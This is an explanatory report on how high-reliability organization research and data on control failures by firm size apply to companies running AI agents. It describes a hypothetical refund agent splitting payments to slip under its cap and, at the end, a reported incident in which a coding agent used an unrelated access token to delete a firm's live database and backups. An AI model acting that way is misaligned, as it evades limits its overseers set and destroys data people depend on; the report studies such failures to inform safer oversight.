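Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe a University of California, Berkeley, project that studied three American operations, namely flights from Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the power grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In a later retrospective, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case. The researchers followed two carriers through training and across the Pacific. Roberts recalls that they relied on close observation because questionnaires and formal interviews are of little use to people who don't yet know what to ask.

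An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people of different ranks argued and negotiated, and a superior gave a direct order only when they couldn't agree. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt flights if he saw danger. His superiors might question his judgment afterwards, but they wouldn't punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him publicly if he was right. Roberts describes a general pattern in which routine work follows the hierarchy, but in emergencies and at the busiest times decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

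Crew members also constantly checked each other's work. A landing plane hooks one of four cables across the deck, each with its own engine below to slow the plane. Because the plane may catch any of them, separate teams set all four engines by hand for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings and reacted to anything unusual. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced personnel estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

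This record is more surprising because the crew was young and almost everyone aboard left within forty months. Half the officers left each year. The crew coped by training constantly, with help from chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who moved from ship to ship. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

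### Five principles for a firm with agents

In 1999 the organizational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five principles. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, later turned them into a questionnaire for hospital nurses, which gives an idea of what they mean in everyday work:

| Principle | Meaning | On a hospital ward |
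|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staying wary of the unexpected and looking for trouble in advance | Nurses warn the next shift what to look out for |
| Reluctance to simplify | Questioning assumptions and accepted explanations | They discuss other ways to do routine work |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keeping up a shared, current picture of the work | They know who has which skills |
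| Commitment to resilience | Catching, containing and recovering from errors | They discuss mistakes and how to prevent them |
| Deference to expertise | Letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank | They pool their knowledge in a crisis |

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe urge ordinary businesses to work like high reliability organizations. For a firm that runs AI agents, some of the principles are easier to follow with ten employees and others with 10,000.

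A firm preoccupied with failure would investigate near misses as well as damage. If a filter stops the refund agent from changing a customer's bank details, someone should report the attempt and find out why the agent made it. Larger firms have more near misses to learn from. Suppose agents attempt something dangerous once in every 100,000 actions. The small firm in the earlier example of review hours, whose agents take 480 actions a day, would see an attempt about every seven months. The large one, with 160,000 actions a day, would see one or two daily. The small firm therefore has to learn mostly from other companies' accidents, while the large firm can learn from its own near misses, but only if somebody reads the reports. At Knight Capital, nobody read the 97 emails warning of a problem.

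A firm that was reluctant to simplify would not close a case with "the model made a mistake". If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the model may well have made a mistake, but the database may also list two people under the same number. A company of 10,000 can ask a database engineer and a fraud specialist, who will probably suspect different causes. In a company of ten, the person who set up the agent may be the only one with a theory, so the owner might have to pay a contractor for a second opinion.

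Sensitivity to operations means somebody knows which agents are running and what they are doing now. During the day this is much easier in a firm of ten, where people can just ask each other, than in a firm of 10,000, which needs a register and a monitoring team. At night the larger firm has the advantage. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. A large company can afford that, but a small one would do better to switch its agents off when everyone goes home.

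For resilience, the firm would practise restoring its backups and doing the agent's work by hand. Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy ran some units below capacity so that they could take over if another unit failed. Suppose a refund takes a person three minutes. A small shop with 20 refunds a day could process them by hand in an hour, but a retailer with 500 a day would need 25 hours of staff time. If the retailer has dismissed the staff who used to process refunds, its managers will hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent. The large firm can spare people for a drill more easily than the small one, but it has more to recover.

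Deference to expertise would give a junior engineer the right to halt an agent without asking, and protect her if she was wrong. A large company can write this into policy, though she may have trouble finding out how to stop another department's agent. In a small company she probably knows how, but she has nobody else to appeal to if the founder is annoyed about sales lost because of the halt.

People with the right to halt an agent also need a safe way to do it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can only call off a landing, and that a plane over open sea can almost always circle safely. At a crowded airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving customer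 records may leave them split between two databases, so the firm has to design a safe stop beforehand. Letting a junior engineer stop an agent also doesn't justify letting her widen its permissions.

### Will complex systems fail anyway?

The Berkeley researchers were responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't follow as they happen. With *tight coupling*, one event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Good management can't remove these properties, and extra safety devices add to the complexity.

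A shop with several agents could have both. Suppose a pricing agent cuts the price of a coat because customers keep returning it. An advertising agent buys more ads for the coat because it is now a bargain. A refund agent then pays the difference to everyone who bought it at the old price, as the shop's price guarantee requires. The ads bring in more buyers, more of them return the coat, and the pricing agent cuts the price again. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the shop has lost a lot of money overnight.

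Perrow also saw a contradiction in managing such a system. Its complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, but its tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan exactly. The carriers partly resolved this, because the same crew followed orders in routine work and let authority shift when something went wrong. But this still depends on someone noticing the problem in time, which the owner of the coat shop couldn't do while asleep.

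Leveson and colleagues think Perrow identified real dangers but predicted badly where accidents would happen. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems he considered most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing among the safer systems, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it failed, which would make his argument circular.

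Their better objection is that engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept planes far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The shop could let its pricing agent change prices only once a day, after a person has read the list. That would break the loop but sacrifice some of the speed the owner bought the agents for.

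Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, where discipline, money and the fear of disaster ought to have favored high reliability, and found a long series of near misses. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighter planes to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

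Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He also argued that military units had reasons to play down such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them. Leveson and colleagues reply that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or of strong defenses. The officer in the car might be an example of either. It seems clear that an alarm meant to protect the base created the danger, and that a firm can't count on someone being close enough to intervene.

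### How reviewers came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen damage to such rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how they dealt with it.

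Vaughan found little deliberate rule-breaking. Engineers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and reported it through NASA's several levels of formal review before each launch. Each safe return made the next instance of damage look more acceptable. She called this the *normalization of deviance*. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials questioned their evidence, which was incomplete, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers.

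The second ring also did harm. According to Leveson and colleagues, decision makers chose to launch partly because they believed it would hold if the first ring failed, but the first ring's failure caused the second to fail.

Something similar could happen with the refund agent. Suppose it sometimes splits a $90 refund into two payments of $45 to stay under its $50 cap. The first reviewer checks the case, finds that the customer was owed the money and files it as harmless. After thirty such cases, the reviewers have a category for them. The agent now pays out more than the risk staff approved, though nobody decided to raise the cap. *Challenger* is a reason to distrust a long record of approvals as evidence of safety, but it is not an argument for less review, because the owner of a small shop could get used to the same thing without any formal review. When reviewers accept a known fault,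 they can at least write down in advance what would make them stop the agent.

### Choosing cases by their good records

The Berkeley researchers began with organizations that rarely failed and looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues object that this method can't establish what caused the good records. Even if every safe carrier trains constantly, the unsafe organizations nobody visited may have trained just as much. Roberts acknowledges that most studies of high reliability organizations still use cases chosen this way.

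Watching a modern carrier crew at work can't show how much of the Navy's safety record comes from training and teamwork. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to its own figures, quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Training and teamwork may explain much of that drop, but since the 1940s carriers have also acquired better landing systems and angled decks, which let a plane that misses the cables take off again. The Navy also has fewer planes to lose now.

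Leveson and colleagues also argue that HRO researchers confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified. When its legs unfolded, they produced brief false signals, which engineers had expected, but the software treated them as a landing and shut off the engines. Nuclear reactors of the Chernobyl design are also very reliable by this definition, with a calculated 10,000 years between failures, yet one of them caused the Chernobyl disaster.

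The coat shop's agents were reliable in this sense too. Conversely, an agent with read-only access that misdiagnoses half of all faults is unreliable but can't do much damage by itself. An agent's error rate is therefore a poor measure of its safety, and a firm that tests each agent separately may miss losses that several can cause together.

### Evidence from hospital wards

Most of the statistical evidence on whether the five principles work outside the original cases comes from hospitals. For *The Safety Organizing Scale*, 1,685 nurses in 13 American hospitals rated their wards on nine statements, each from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the average scores with the medication errors and patient falls that 94 of the wards reported over the next six months. Wards that scored one point higher reported about 49% fewer medication errors and 47% fewer falls.

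This study didn't control for the number of beds. Larger wards report more errors because they have more patients, and they also scored lower on the scale, so part of the apparent benefit of a high score may have come from having fewer patients. Vogus and Sutcliffe's second paper, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), did control for beds. Across 78 wards, a one-point higher score was associated with 29% fewer reported medication errors (95% confidence interval 8% to 46%).

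Even that figure is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly any wards differed by a full point; the standard deviation was only 0.35. A ward one standard deviation better than average would have about 11% fewer reported errors, or one or two fewer than the usual twelve in six months. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than the difference in reliability between an ordinary workplace and an aircraft carrier.

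A ward may also have few reported errors because its nurses leave many unreported. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier estimates that reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. However, head nurses gave lower safety ratings to wards that reported more errors, so the reports probably reflect safety to some extent. The two papers also draw on surveys from the same period and the same group of Catholic hospitals, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither paper tested whether errors fell when researchers changed how a ward worked.

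Most usefully for companies, the second paper suggests that alert staff and written rules can strengthen each other, so a firm may not have to choose between them. About half the wards treated most of their patients according to *care pathways*, standard plans that set out the steps of treatment. On these wards, high scores went with a larger reduction in reported errors, about three fewer per ward. Vogus and Sutcliffe think the plans make it clear who does what, so nurses can spot a mistake sooner, and they cite Adler and Borys's theory of enabling rules in support.

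Other hospital results are mixed. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* reviews eight studies. One found no significant link between a hospital's overall score for progress toward becoming an HRO and its rate of serious harm (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). The safety culture part of the score was linked to less harm (odds ratio 0.63), but testing several parts separately makes it more likely that one will appear important by chance. Another study associated HRO methods with 32% fewer serious safety events and even larger falls in some hospital-acquired conditions. But hospitals that join a safety campaign tend to change many things at once, so the five principles may not explain all of the improvement. *Safety III*, which argues for a different approach, notes that progress against preventable harm in healthcare has been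 fairly limited since 1999 despite a great deal of effort.

### Money, time and a single goal

Even if the practices work, ordinary firms may be unable to sustain them. Taxpayers fund aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and a utility such as PG&E collects regulated rates from customers who mostly can't switch. That income pays for staff whose work overlaps. In a carrier's combat center, Rochlin and colleagues found several people who were "just watching" the work of others. Most companies would cut those jobs first in a bad year.

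HROs also knew their technology extremely well. La Porte and a co-author, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years, and carriers adopted new equipment slowly. By contrast, nobody can predict everything an AI agent will do with an unusual request, and the vendor may replace the model within months.

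The Navy's way of handling change is still worth copying. A crew returning from a refit spends weeks landing and moving single aircraft before gradually taking on more. A retailer could likewise limit each new version of its refund agent to ten refunds on the first day, have a person check them all, and raise the limit to a hundred a day the following week.

Safety is also less likely to come first in a company. Leveson and colleagues argue that in peacetime an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little loss, so safety rarely conflicts with its other goals. Rochlin and colleagues saw more tension between safety and the pressure to get planes into the air, but both groups would probably agree that the conflict is greater in a business. Even NASA put its staff under schedule pressure. Before it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, managers gave shuttle staff a screensaver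 that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station. Targets for using AI, such as Amazon's, can put engineers under similar pressure.

The last condition is long training. Air traffic controllers and grid operators are carefully selected and stay in their jobs for years, and a carrier crew rehearses for months before it deploys. Many people who supervise agents have no training in supervision beyond using the product.

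Few companies can or need to create these conditions throughout the business. A firm can run its meeting-notes agent by trial and error and reserve the rehearsals and overlapping checks for an agent with access to the live customer database. A ten-person firm might have only one or two such agents, which makes the expense more manageable.

### People and agents as one organization

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applied research on high reliability organizations (HROs) to AI before today's agents existed. Dietterich argues that powerful technology magnifies human failures, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as an HRO. A more accurate model isn't enough if the people around it can't handle its mistakes.

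Dietterich draws three lessons. First, designers should build the five principles into the combined system. The AI would monitor its own behavior, the people and the surroundings for anomalies, combine several different models so that one model's flaw doesn't decide the outcome, and send each problem to the person best able to solve it. Second, AI should stay out of situations where the organization around it can't be highly reliable. Third, the AI should watch for overconfidence and fading attention in its human colleagues, and have the power to halt operations when it finds them.

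He illustrates the second lesson with face recognition. Over 15 deployments, the South Wales Police in Britain found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check every alarm could perhaps tolerate that rate, but it would be dangerous when a lone officer with a body camera faces someone who may be armed.

Before buying an agent that looks for fraud, a small shop can check whether anyone will have time to review the orders the agent flags. If it flags 100 orders a day and 91 are legitimate, an owner without that time will soon be canceling good orders or ignoring the warnings. A large retailer has people to do the reviews, but it can have the same problem if their targets leave them ten seconds per order.

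Dietterich's paper is a short argument without an experiment. Its strictest conclusion, that only high-reliability organizations should deploy AI, would rule out nearly every company if it applied to all uses. The third lesson also creates a new problem, because an agent with the power to stop people's work needs oversight itself. The second lesson is still sound, since it requires only checking whether a particular group of people can cope with a particular system's errors.

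More recently, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) applied organization theory to the agents themselves in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. HRO research is only a small part of what they draw on. They discuss, for example, whether to give one agent every tool or to divide the tools among specialists. A single agent needs a more capable model and is more likely to misuse its tools the more it has. Dividing the tools gives each agent less power, but the team can fail through poor coordination. For medical agents, they suggest that dividing the work by step, as on an assembly line, makes errors easier to trace than dividing it by medical specialty.

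Xian and colleagues call a principle *H* constructive if it improves a system's average performance over a set of tasks, compared with a baseline principle *H*₀:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

Here *S* is the system of agents, *R* is the measure of performance, and E is the average over the tasks. This definition is sensible for most purposes, but an average can hide the rare disasters that HRO researchers care about. If a new arrangement raises the share of repairs an agent completes from 90% to 95% but also lets the agent delete the order database once a year, the arrangement will look constructive unless *R* gives that one deletion enormous weight. Xian and colleagues also warn that agents differ from employees, for instance by failing to stick to their assigned roles over a long exchange, so a principle that works for people needs to be tested again on agents.

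### Small teams inside large organizations

An aircraft carrier has about 6,000 people aboard, but the Berkeley researchers mainly described flight operations. Roberts acknowledges that they studied parts of larger organizations and that those parts may not represent the whole. For example, they studied PG&E's grid and nuclear plant, but PG&E also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people.

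The hospital studies support the same conclusion. Scores differed significantly between wards in the same hospital, under the same senior managers. Wards with more beds scored somewhat lower, but the number of beds accounted for only about 9% of the variation (a correlation of −0.30). Trust in the head nurse correlated slightly more strongly with the score, at 0.33.

Research on high reliability organizations supports claims about structure better than claims about size. Reliability seems to depend on whether the people near the work check each other, speak up about mistakes and can stop an operation without permission. A team of ten can do all this in a company of any size. Nobody appears to have compared small firms that follow these practices with large firms that don't, so the research doesn't show how far the practices make up for a lack of staff.

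A ten-person company also lacks the support that a ten-person team on a carrier gets from the Navy, which provides training, spare parts and chief petty officers. Those chiefs bring lessons from one ship to the next. The owner of a small shop has nobody to do this unless a contractor, a vendor or a trade association tells her how other companies' agents have failed.

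## Firm size and control failures in accounting, banking and workplace safety

Companies haven't used AI agents long enough for anyone to compare accident rates in small and large firms. But they have reported weak accounting controls, bank losses, injuries and cyber attacks for much longer, and researchers have sorted many of those failures by firm size. These records suggest that small and large firms tend to go wrong in different ways, and that fast growth is a separate risk. They mostly concern people supervising other people, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect from agents.

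### Weak accounting controls

American public companies must disclose any *material weakness* in their accounting controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the published accounts could go unnoticed. One example is never comparing the company's books with its bank statements.

Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, studied 779 companies that disclosed such weaknesses between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, growing rapidly or restructuring. Those with company-wide weaknesses were typically smaller, younger and short of money, while those with weaknesses only in particular accounts were typically financially healthy but had complex, diversified and rapidly changing operations.

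A firm that uses AI agents could have either problem. A founder who runs every agent under her own administrator account has a company-wide weakness, because she can't restrict one agent without restricting them all, and the log won't show which of them deleted a file. A large retailer may give each agent its own account but, when it expands into Japan, enter a refund cap of 5,000 yen in a field that the software treats as dollars.

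Company-wide control weaknesses are probably worse than weaknesses in particular processes. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* found a higher risk of reporting fraud at companies with company-wide weaknesses, but no such difference for weaknesses in particular processes. The most likely reason was that weak controls gave managers more opportunity to commit fraud. Ge and McVay (2005) studied an earlier group of 261 companies and found that a lack of separation of duties was a common weakness. Compensating controls are meant to address this weakness in small firms.

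These studies count only weaknesses that somebody found and the company disclosed. They also leave out private firms. Even a "small" public company may have hundreds of employees, so the results may not hold for a business with four employees.

Small public companies still report ineffective controls far more often than large ones. In fiscal 2025, 37.3% of the smallest class of companies did so, compared with 3.8% of the largest, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. Ideagen sells the data, and the smallest class includes some shell companies with hardly any staff. But the companies' explanation is believable. Of the management reports that found controls ineffective, 83.6% cited too few accounting staff or too little training.

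Weak controls don't always lead to errors, however. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, includes figures on how many companies had to correct a material error in accounts they had already published:

| Type of company | Average share per year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|
| At least $700 million in publicly held shares | 1.5% |
| $75 million to $700 million | 2.7% |
| Less than $75 million | 2.5% |
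| "Emerging growth" companies | 4.0% |

The smallest companies corrected their accounts less than twice as often as the largest, and no more often than those in the middle. Their accounts may be simpler and easier to get right, or more of their errors may go undetected because the law doesn't require an outside auditor to test their controls. Emerging growth companies, which are generally young but can have more than $1 billion in revenue, had the highest rate, so being young seems to have mattered more than being small. If the gap between small and large firms is similarly limited for agent accidents, a checklist of controls will make small firms look much worse than a count of their accidents would.

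An auditor's approval is also limited evidence that a company's controls work. GAO cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts, which found that auditors had given a timely warning about the controls in only 34% of cases.

This kind of checking costs large companies a much smaller share of their revenue. In a 2023 survey that GAO quotes, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance with the accounting rules, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. That is up to 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and under 0.02% for one earning $10 billion or more. Complexity also raises the cost. Companies with ten or more locations spent $1.6 million on average, while those with one spent $700,000.

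Some of the weaknesses would matter directly to a firm with agents. KPMG's *Trends in Material Weaknesses* (2025) analysed 238 companies that had reported weaknesses. Among those whose weaknesses involved computer systems, the great majority managed user access poorly, for example by giving people inappropriate rights or leaving accounts open after employees had left. Others had poor change control or didn't enforce separation of duties in their software. A company that forgets to close a former employee's account will probably also forget to close the account of an agent it has stopped using. KPMG, which sells advice on such problems, also points to companies that went public in 2021 and 2022 with small back-office teams.

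### Do the largest banks lose more?

Banks count their actual *operational losses*, whereas an accounting weakness is only a risk of loss. Operational losses are caused by failed processes, people or systems, or by outside events, and range from a payment sent to the wrong account to a settlement for misleading customers.

Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 38 American banking groups, covering 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 each between 2001 and 2016. A group with 1% more assets had about 1.2% more losses. At that rate, a bank with twice the assets would have about 2.3 times the losses (2^1.2), or 15% more per dollar of assets. A bank ten times as large would lose about 58% more per dollar.

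The largest banks also had more trouble fixing problems. Among the smaller banks in the sample, high past losses were generally followed by lower ones, which suggests that the banks had fixed the cause. At the largest banks, losses tended to continue. Wells Fargo said it had dropped the sales targets blamed for the opening of millions of accounts without customers' permission. But three years after the scandal broke, some employees told *The New York Times* that they were still under heavy pressure to get more money out of customers.

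The main weakness of this evidence is that it includes no small banks. Every group in the sample had at least $50 billion in assets, so the study compares the largest banks with other very large ones. It can't show whether a bank with one branch does better or worse than either.

About 80% of the losses came from failing in a duty to clients, faulty products or improper business practices, and 0.5% came from disruptions and system failures. Both kinds of loss rose with size, but the first kind accounted for almost all of the link between size and total losses. These results are therefore more relevant to an agent that sells insurance, which might sell a customer a policy she can't use, than to one that repairs the checkout.

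Curti and colleagues suggest complexity as one explanation, because banking groups with more subsidiaries and more lines of business had higher losses per dollar. But groups with closer ties to the rest of the financial system also had higher losses, and they may take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. The two explanations are hard to separate because the largest banks tend to be both complex and well connected. The government won't rescue an online shop whose agent has emptied its bank account, so the finding applies to other businesses only to the extent that complexity is the cause.

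Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021), in *Business complexity and risk management*, had a better way to test the effect of complexity. Between 1996 and 1999, American regulators relaxed their limits on banks' activities outside traditional banking. The study compared banks that the limits had constrained with other banks, and with financial firms that had never been subject to the limits. The constrained banks' operational risk rose as they moved into new kinds of business. A 2016 draft reported increases in both the number and size of loss events.

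This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the rule change came from outside the banks. However, the new business may itself have been riskier. A bank that starts underwriting securities takes on work that can lead to expensive lawsuits, as well as another department to oversee. Similarly, a retailer that adds an agent to approve customer loans has a more complex set of agents, but much of the added risk comes from lending.

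### What happens when a bank grows quickly

Growth is the closest thing in these studies to fast adoption of agents. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov studied growth in 38 large American banking groups, using 376,443 losses from 2001 to 2018. They compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences between banks, such as culture or type of business, couldn't explain the result. When a bank's assets had grown about 17 percentage points faster over the previous year (one standard deviation), its losses per dollar of assets were 23.8% higher. For the median bank, this came to an extra $8.3 million per quarter.

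The effect came from banks that expanded, not from shrinking banks that had sold off risky business. It appeared whether banks bought other banks or grew on their own, and was somewhat larger for acquisitions. Staff growth was also associated with higher losses, but mainly in the fastest-growing quarter of cases. Frame and colleagues think managers struggle to oversee and integrate so many new people. Growth was less harmful at banks with more independent directors, which lends some support to using independent checkers.

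The same study gives reason to doubt that size itself causes the losses. When Frame and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and accounted for growth, larger size went with slightly lower losses per dollar, though not in every version of the analysis. Curti and colleagues had mainly compared banks with each other. The largest banks may have poor records because of the businesses they chose or the way they grew, in which case a well-run bank could become just as large without the same losses.

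Growth at large banks is only a rough substitute for adopting agents, so the 23.8% figure is weak evidence of what would happen at a software company that doubled its agents. Bank managers also choose when to expand, and those who take risks with growth may take other risks at the same time. Frame and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each bank's growth from staff growth at similar banks, and the result held.

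The reason for the effect may apply to AI agents better than its measured size does. Suppose a firm adds reviewers each quarter to match the number of agents it had the quarter before. If the number of agents grows by 10% a quarter, the reviewers can cover 91% of the work (1 ÷ 1.1). If it doubles every quarter, they can cover only half. When growth stops, they catch up within a quarter. This is roughly what happened at the banks, where growth from more than a year earlier no longer had a detectable effect on losses. A firm that wants many agents could avoid much of the risk by pausing between expansions until its reviewers have caught up.

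### Injuries and cyber attacks

In its releases for the early 2010s, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that private workplaces with 50 to 249 employees had the highest rates of injury and illness, and those with fewer than 11 had the lowest. One possible explanation is that mid-sized employers have outgrown the owner's daily supervision but can't yet afford a safety officer. A firm with sixty AI agents could similarly have too many for its owner to supervise daily but be unable to afford someone dedicated to overseeing them.

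But the low rate in tiny workplaces may partly reflect poor records, since American employers with ten or fewer staff don't routinely have to keep an injury log. Deaths are much harder to overlook, and studies of deaths at work have generally found the highest rates in the smallest workplaces. The type of work also varies with size. Many tiny workplaces are offices and shops, where serious injuries are rare. A small workplace may also be part of a large firm. A restaurant with fifteen staff, for example, may belong to a chain that employs 100,000 people and writes its safety rules.

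Frame and colleagues found that banks' losses from breaches of employment or safety law also increased with growth. That category includes discrimination claims as well as injuries and made up only about 3% of losses, so the finding is weak evidence about workplace safety.

Cyber attacks show a different pattern. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), researchers questioned British businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous twelve months:

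| Size of business | Identified a breach or attack | Victim of cyber crime | Reviews its immediate suppliers' cyber risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 17% | 12% |
| Small | 46% | 24% | 22% |
| Medium | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Large | 69% | 48% | 48% |

Large businesses do more to protect themselves and still report more attacks. For instance, 76% of them had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses. The plans may still help, because large businesses also have more staff for criminals to email and more money to steal, and are more likely to have someone who notices an attack.

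The survey counts only the breaches and attacks that businesses identify and are willing to report. The share of businesses reporting one fell from 50% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, mainly because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). These businesses may have received fewer phishing emails, or the emails may have become harder to recognise.

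An attack isn't necessarily a control failure. About half of the businesses that reported a breach or attack had experienced only phishing, and if an employee recognizes a fraudulent email and deletes it, the control has worked. Only 3% of businesses had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing.

Expensive incidents can be a greater burden on small businesses relative to their size. A business's worst incident usually cost nothing, but in the most expensive 5% of cases it cost at least £4,000 for micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones. Those minimums equal £400 per employee in a business of ten and £40 per employee in one of 250. An accident involving an AI agent could likewise be a serious problem for a small firm when the same loss would be a nuisance to a large one, even if large firms have more accidents.

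### Where the comparison with agents may break down

The accounting evidence fits the view that small firms have control failures because they lack basic controls, and large firms because their operations are complex. The bank studies support the point about complexity but can't test the one about small firms. The injury and cyber figures depend too much on who keeps good records to settle the question. The strongest evidence links control failures to fast growth, at least in large banks, and the accounting study also found fast growth among companies with weak controls.

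Agents could let a firm become more complex without hiring more people. A company that wants 200 more employees has to recruit, pay and train them, which takes months and usually forces it to appoint some managers. A ten-person company can copy an agent 200 times in an afternoon. It could then lack controls like a small firm, while being as complex as a large one and growing as fast as a reckless bank. Sorting agent accidents by headcount would group this company with a ten-person bakery that has one agent, so researchers would do better to record the number of agents, what they can do and how quickly the firm added them.

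Copying also makes mistakes easier to correct. If 200 clerks have learned the wrong refund rule, someone has to retrain all of them, and some will forget. One person can correct the rule in a minute for 200 agents that take it from the same file, but can introduce an error just as quickly.

Agents at different firms may also fail together. In *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think*, Berger, Curti and colleagues (2018) find that banks' operational losses can threaten the stability of the financial system. This challenges, even for banks, the view in the studies above that most failures are one company's own doing. Firms that use the same AI model are connected more directly, because an update could give all their agents the same fault at once.

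If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a serious agent failure, and the failures are independent, about ten shops will have one in a typical year. If the failures all come from a fault in a shared model, there will be none in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 shops will have one at once. The average is the same, but the second case is much worse for a shop that relies on an outside contractor, because the contractor's other clients will all need help at the same time. A large retailer with its own engineers has an advantage, provided those engineers know how to run the business without the agent.

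Shared failures would also make the statistics less informative. A thousand failures caused by one update are closer to one observation than to a thousand. If the faulty model happened to be popular with small firms, they would look careless in a survey that year but safe in one from the year before.

Agents also work faster than the people in these records. A clerk who spends three minutes on each refund and wrongly pays out $50 each time will lose $1,000 in an hour. An agent that makes the same mistake every ten seconds will lose $18,000 in the same hour. If someone notices within ten minutes, the loss is $3,000. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the loss is more than $1.1 million. A cap of $500 a day would limit the loss over those four days to $2,000.

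## What went wrong when deployed agents caused damage

Nobody keeps loss records for AI agents like the ones banks keep for their own mistakes. Founders, vendors and journalists have described only a few accidents in enough detail to compare. For each one, it helps to ask who started the agent, what it could access, which safeguard was missing, how soon people noticed, how much they recovered and what changed afterwards.

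If the arguments about firm size are right, small firms should notice an accident sooner, because someone is usually close to the agent, but recover worse, because they have fewer backups and engineers. Large firms should limit the damage but take longer to notice or admit it. The cases fit the predictions about timing, though probably for reasons other than size. They give much weaker support to the predictions about recovery and damage.

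### PocketOS and its hosting company

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, which was stored with the hosting company Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, published about 30 hours later. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's test system when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data. The deletion also removed the backups in the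 same volume, and the newest one Crane could still restore was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

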